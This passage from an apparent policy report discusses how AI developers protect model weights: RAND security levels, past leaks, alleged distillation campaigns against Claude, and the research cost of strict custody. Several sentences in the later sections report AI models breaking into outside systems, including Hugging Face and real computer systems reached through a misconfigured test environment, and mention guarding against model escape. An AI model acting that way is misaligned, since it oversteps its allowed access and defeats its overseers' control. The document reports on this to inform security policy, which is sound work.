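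Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic would check whether it was "highly protected against non-state attackers" before releasing a model that needed its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. It activated those safeguards that month as a precaution, without having determined that its newest model required them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls on its weights. For example, a second employee must approve access, only company-managed devices can log in to systems that hold the weights, and technical restrictions prevent anyone from saving the weights to cloud storage outside a set perimeter.

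Anthropic also rewrote its safety policy that month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the 2023 original tied stricter safeguards, including those against weight theft, to set levels of model ability. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a separate chapter of recommendations for the whole industry. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now requires protection against insiders, and that its recommendations cite RAND's SL4 and cover insiders up to and including the chief executive.

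Recommending SL4 to everyone is a weaker commitment than promising to reach it. An unofficial summary, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic doubted it could meet its highest requirements alone and cited RAND's view that robust protection against states was not yet possible. But RAND said this only of SL5 and did not rule out SL4, which would stop most routine state operations.

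OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet Californian and European law, describes similar controls on unreleased weights. OpenAI encrypts them, requires several people to approve access, keeps detailed logs and limits the rate at which staff can use the interfaces to them. It also screens employees and contractors, and outside auditors check its security against general industry standards. The framework does not state which class of attacker OpenAI expects these measures to stop, so an outsider cannot place them on RAND's scale.

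RAND counted one definite leak of a leading model's weights, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and one arguable case, a model from the French company Mistral that an employee of an early customer leaked in January 2024. Both models' weights apparently got out through people the developers had trusted with a copy, which is a reason to give partners hosted access instead.

There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading American closed model, but this is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. RAND notes that the most capable hacking groups usually operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

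Guarding the weights file also does not prevent people from using the model without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, which worked for several weeks, and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of it through an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, so a stricter rule about copies would not have stopped them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's post on rud.is, notes that the company's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

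### Copying a model through its answers

RAND included distillation among its 38 routes because an attacker can use it to imitate a model even if the model's weights remain secure. The attacker sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The attacker can also have the stronger model grade the other model's attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training. Developers routinely distil their own models this way to make smaller, cheaper versions.

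The copier's model learns mainly the abilities that the copier's questions elicit, so it can come close to the original on the chosen tasks and lag on others. The copier doesn't learn the original's architecture and still has to pay for its own training and computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are also unlikely to keep the safeguards that hinder work on biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer can fully prevent this kind of copying only by keeping a model for internal use, so that nobody outside can question it.

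Anthropic published that account on February 23, 2026. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly targeted Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

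Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) presented these findings as Anthropic's allegations. Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, account records and similar evidence. It also said that in some cases other firms had seen the same users on their own services. But it published only a description of this evidence, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

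The totals don't measure how much the three companies gained. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, and DeepSeek's own exchanges would amount to about 0.001%. Distillation on this scale supplements a developer's own training rather than replacing it. But a small amount of well-chosen material can matter a great deal late in training, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader, which is more valuable than the amount of text would suggest.

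Anthropic concluded that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It also argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, because distilling models at scale requires advanced chips. Anthropic competes with the accused laboratories and has long supported such controls, so it has an interest in both conclusions. Its figures are better evidence that copying took place than that copying explains the laboratories' progress.

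Distillation is hard to block. On average, each account used for it held fewer than 700 exchanges, no more than a busy programmer might have, so a cap on individual accounts would inconvenience real customers before it stopped a copier. Limits on outgoing data do not help much either. As plain text, 16 billion tokens fill about 64 gigabytes, or 3% of the space that a trillion weights take up, and they leave through the channel that customers pay to use. Anthropic instead looks for many accounts asking similar questions about the same narrow skill. It has also tightened identity checks and shared its findings with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

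These defences have not ended illicit distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes one such case involving the company's Fable or Mythos-class models, the only case of any kind in the report that involved them.

The main federal measures on advanced models did not directly address distillation. Even Lutnick's order, which cut off foreign users, cited foreign military intelligence, not copying by rival laboratories. In November, the House committees proposed giving American open-weight developers lawful access to leading models for training, which could mean distillation with the owner's permission.

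Rivals can also learn how a model was made. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer's methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, so they cannot be locked away as a single file. Some take only a brief conversation to pass on. Even if a company's weights were perfectly protected, it could lose much of its lead when a researcher changes jobs.

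### What stricter custody costs

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how much strict security can slow research. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company imposed strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", as quoted in Conger's *Autonomous Threat*. In August, OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for all work on its Astra models and on anything related to hacking. A significant number of projects stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the company also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and paused its largest planned training run.

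OpenAI was mainly trying to stop its models from escaping, but Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against escape overlap substantially with defences against spies. Their own design, the SL5 draft, could be even more disruptive. It would require large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, but developers increasingly train one model across several sites that constantly exchange updates over fast connections. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement might make such training infeasible, and are asking for ideas.

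Stricter vetting would affect foreign staff most. The SL5 draft sorts employees into five levels of trust and calls for interviews with the employee and their references at the top two, but it leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government. Ordinary U.S. security clearances are generally open only to citizens, so if developers came to rely on them, many of their researchers could lose access to the weights. The 2025 export rule avoided this by exempting permanent employees. Software that lets people work on the weights without copying them would also help, though less for researchers who need closer access to study a model's inner workings.

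Outside evaluators create a similar conflict. They often need a version of the model without its safeguards to find out the worst it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced three incidents, in which Claude models got into real computer systems, to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. After such an incident, a developer might reasonably give fewer outsiders access. But it would then rely more on its own tests, and outside researchers, at Amazon, found the bypass in Fable 5 in June. A developer could instead run the evaluators' tests inside its own secure systems. At SL5 this would be cumbersome, because every remote office connected to the network would have to meet standards based on those for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The UK's AI Security Institute would need such a room in London or have to send its testers abroad.

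These costs are easier to justify for some models than for others. If an open-weight equivalent of a model will appear in four months, stealing the model gives the thief at most a four-month advantage. RAND left published models out of its analysis because guarding one copy of a public file is pointless. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company whose models can do most of its AI research and are worth more used internally than sold. A thief could use such a model to build better ones, so the advantage might last even after an equivalent was published.

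### Which rule addresses which threat?

Internal security rules for how a developer stores and handles its weights address different threats than export licences or limits on hosted use do.

| Threat | Export licence for weights | Internal security rule | Limit on hosted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sends weights to a risky foreign buyer | Yes | No | No |
| Hackers or spies steal the weights | No, though conditions on a licence can require security | Yes, up to the level achieved | No |
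| An employee or partner leaks the weights | Partly, by limiting who holds a copy | Partly | No |
| A rival distils the model | No | Very little | Partly, by checking identities and watching for patterns |
| A customer uses the model in a cyberattack | No | No | Partly, through filters and account bans |

A foreign laboratory that cannot buy an American model's weights can try to steal them, and if that fails it can open accounts to use the hosted model. Each rule therefore matters more as the others get stronger. Limits on hosted use are hard to enforce against a determined laboratory. The three companies allegedly obtained their 24,000 accounts even though Anthropic did not sell access in China.

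No general federal rule in late 2026 required American developers to protect their weights from theft. BIS had never enforced the storage conditions in its 2025 export rule. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study, compared four ways to fill this gap after examining seven security regimes in other American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care:

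- Congress could make security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models, with inspections, government break-in tests and the power to suspend operations.
- Agencies could buy AI only from developers that meet a standard.
- The industry could certify its own members.
- Developers could continue to regulate themselves, with government help such as shared intelligence and staff vetting.

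Mitch and colleagues expected compulsory standards to give the most security and the widest compliance, but also to cost the industry the most. They thought only this option had much chance of establishing defences against states. They rated self-regulation lowest on security and compliance, because companies would adopt measures unevenly. Purchasing rules fall in between, but they bind only developers that want federal business. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so such rules might have had little influence over the company whose models worried officials most.
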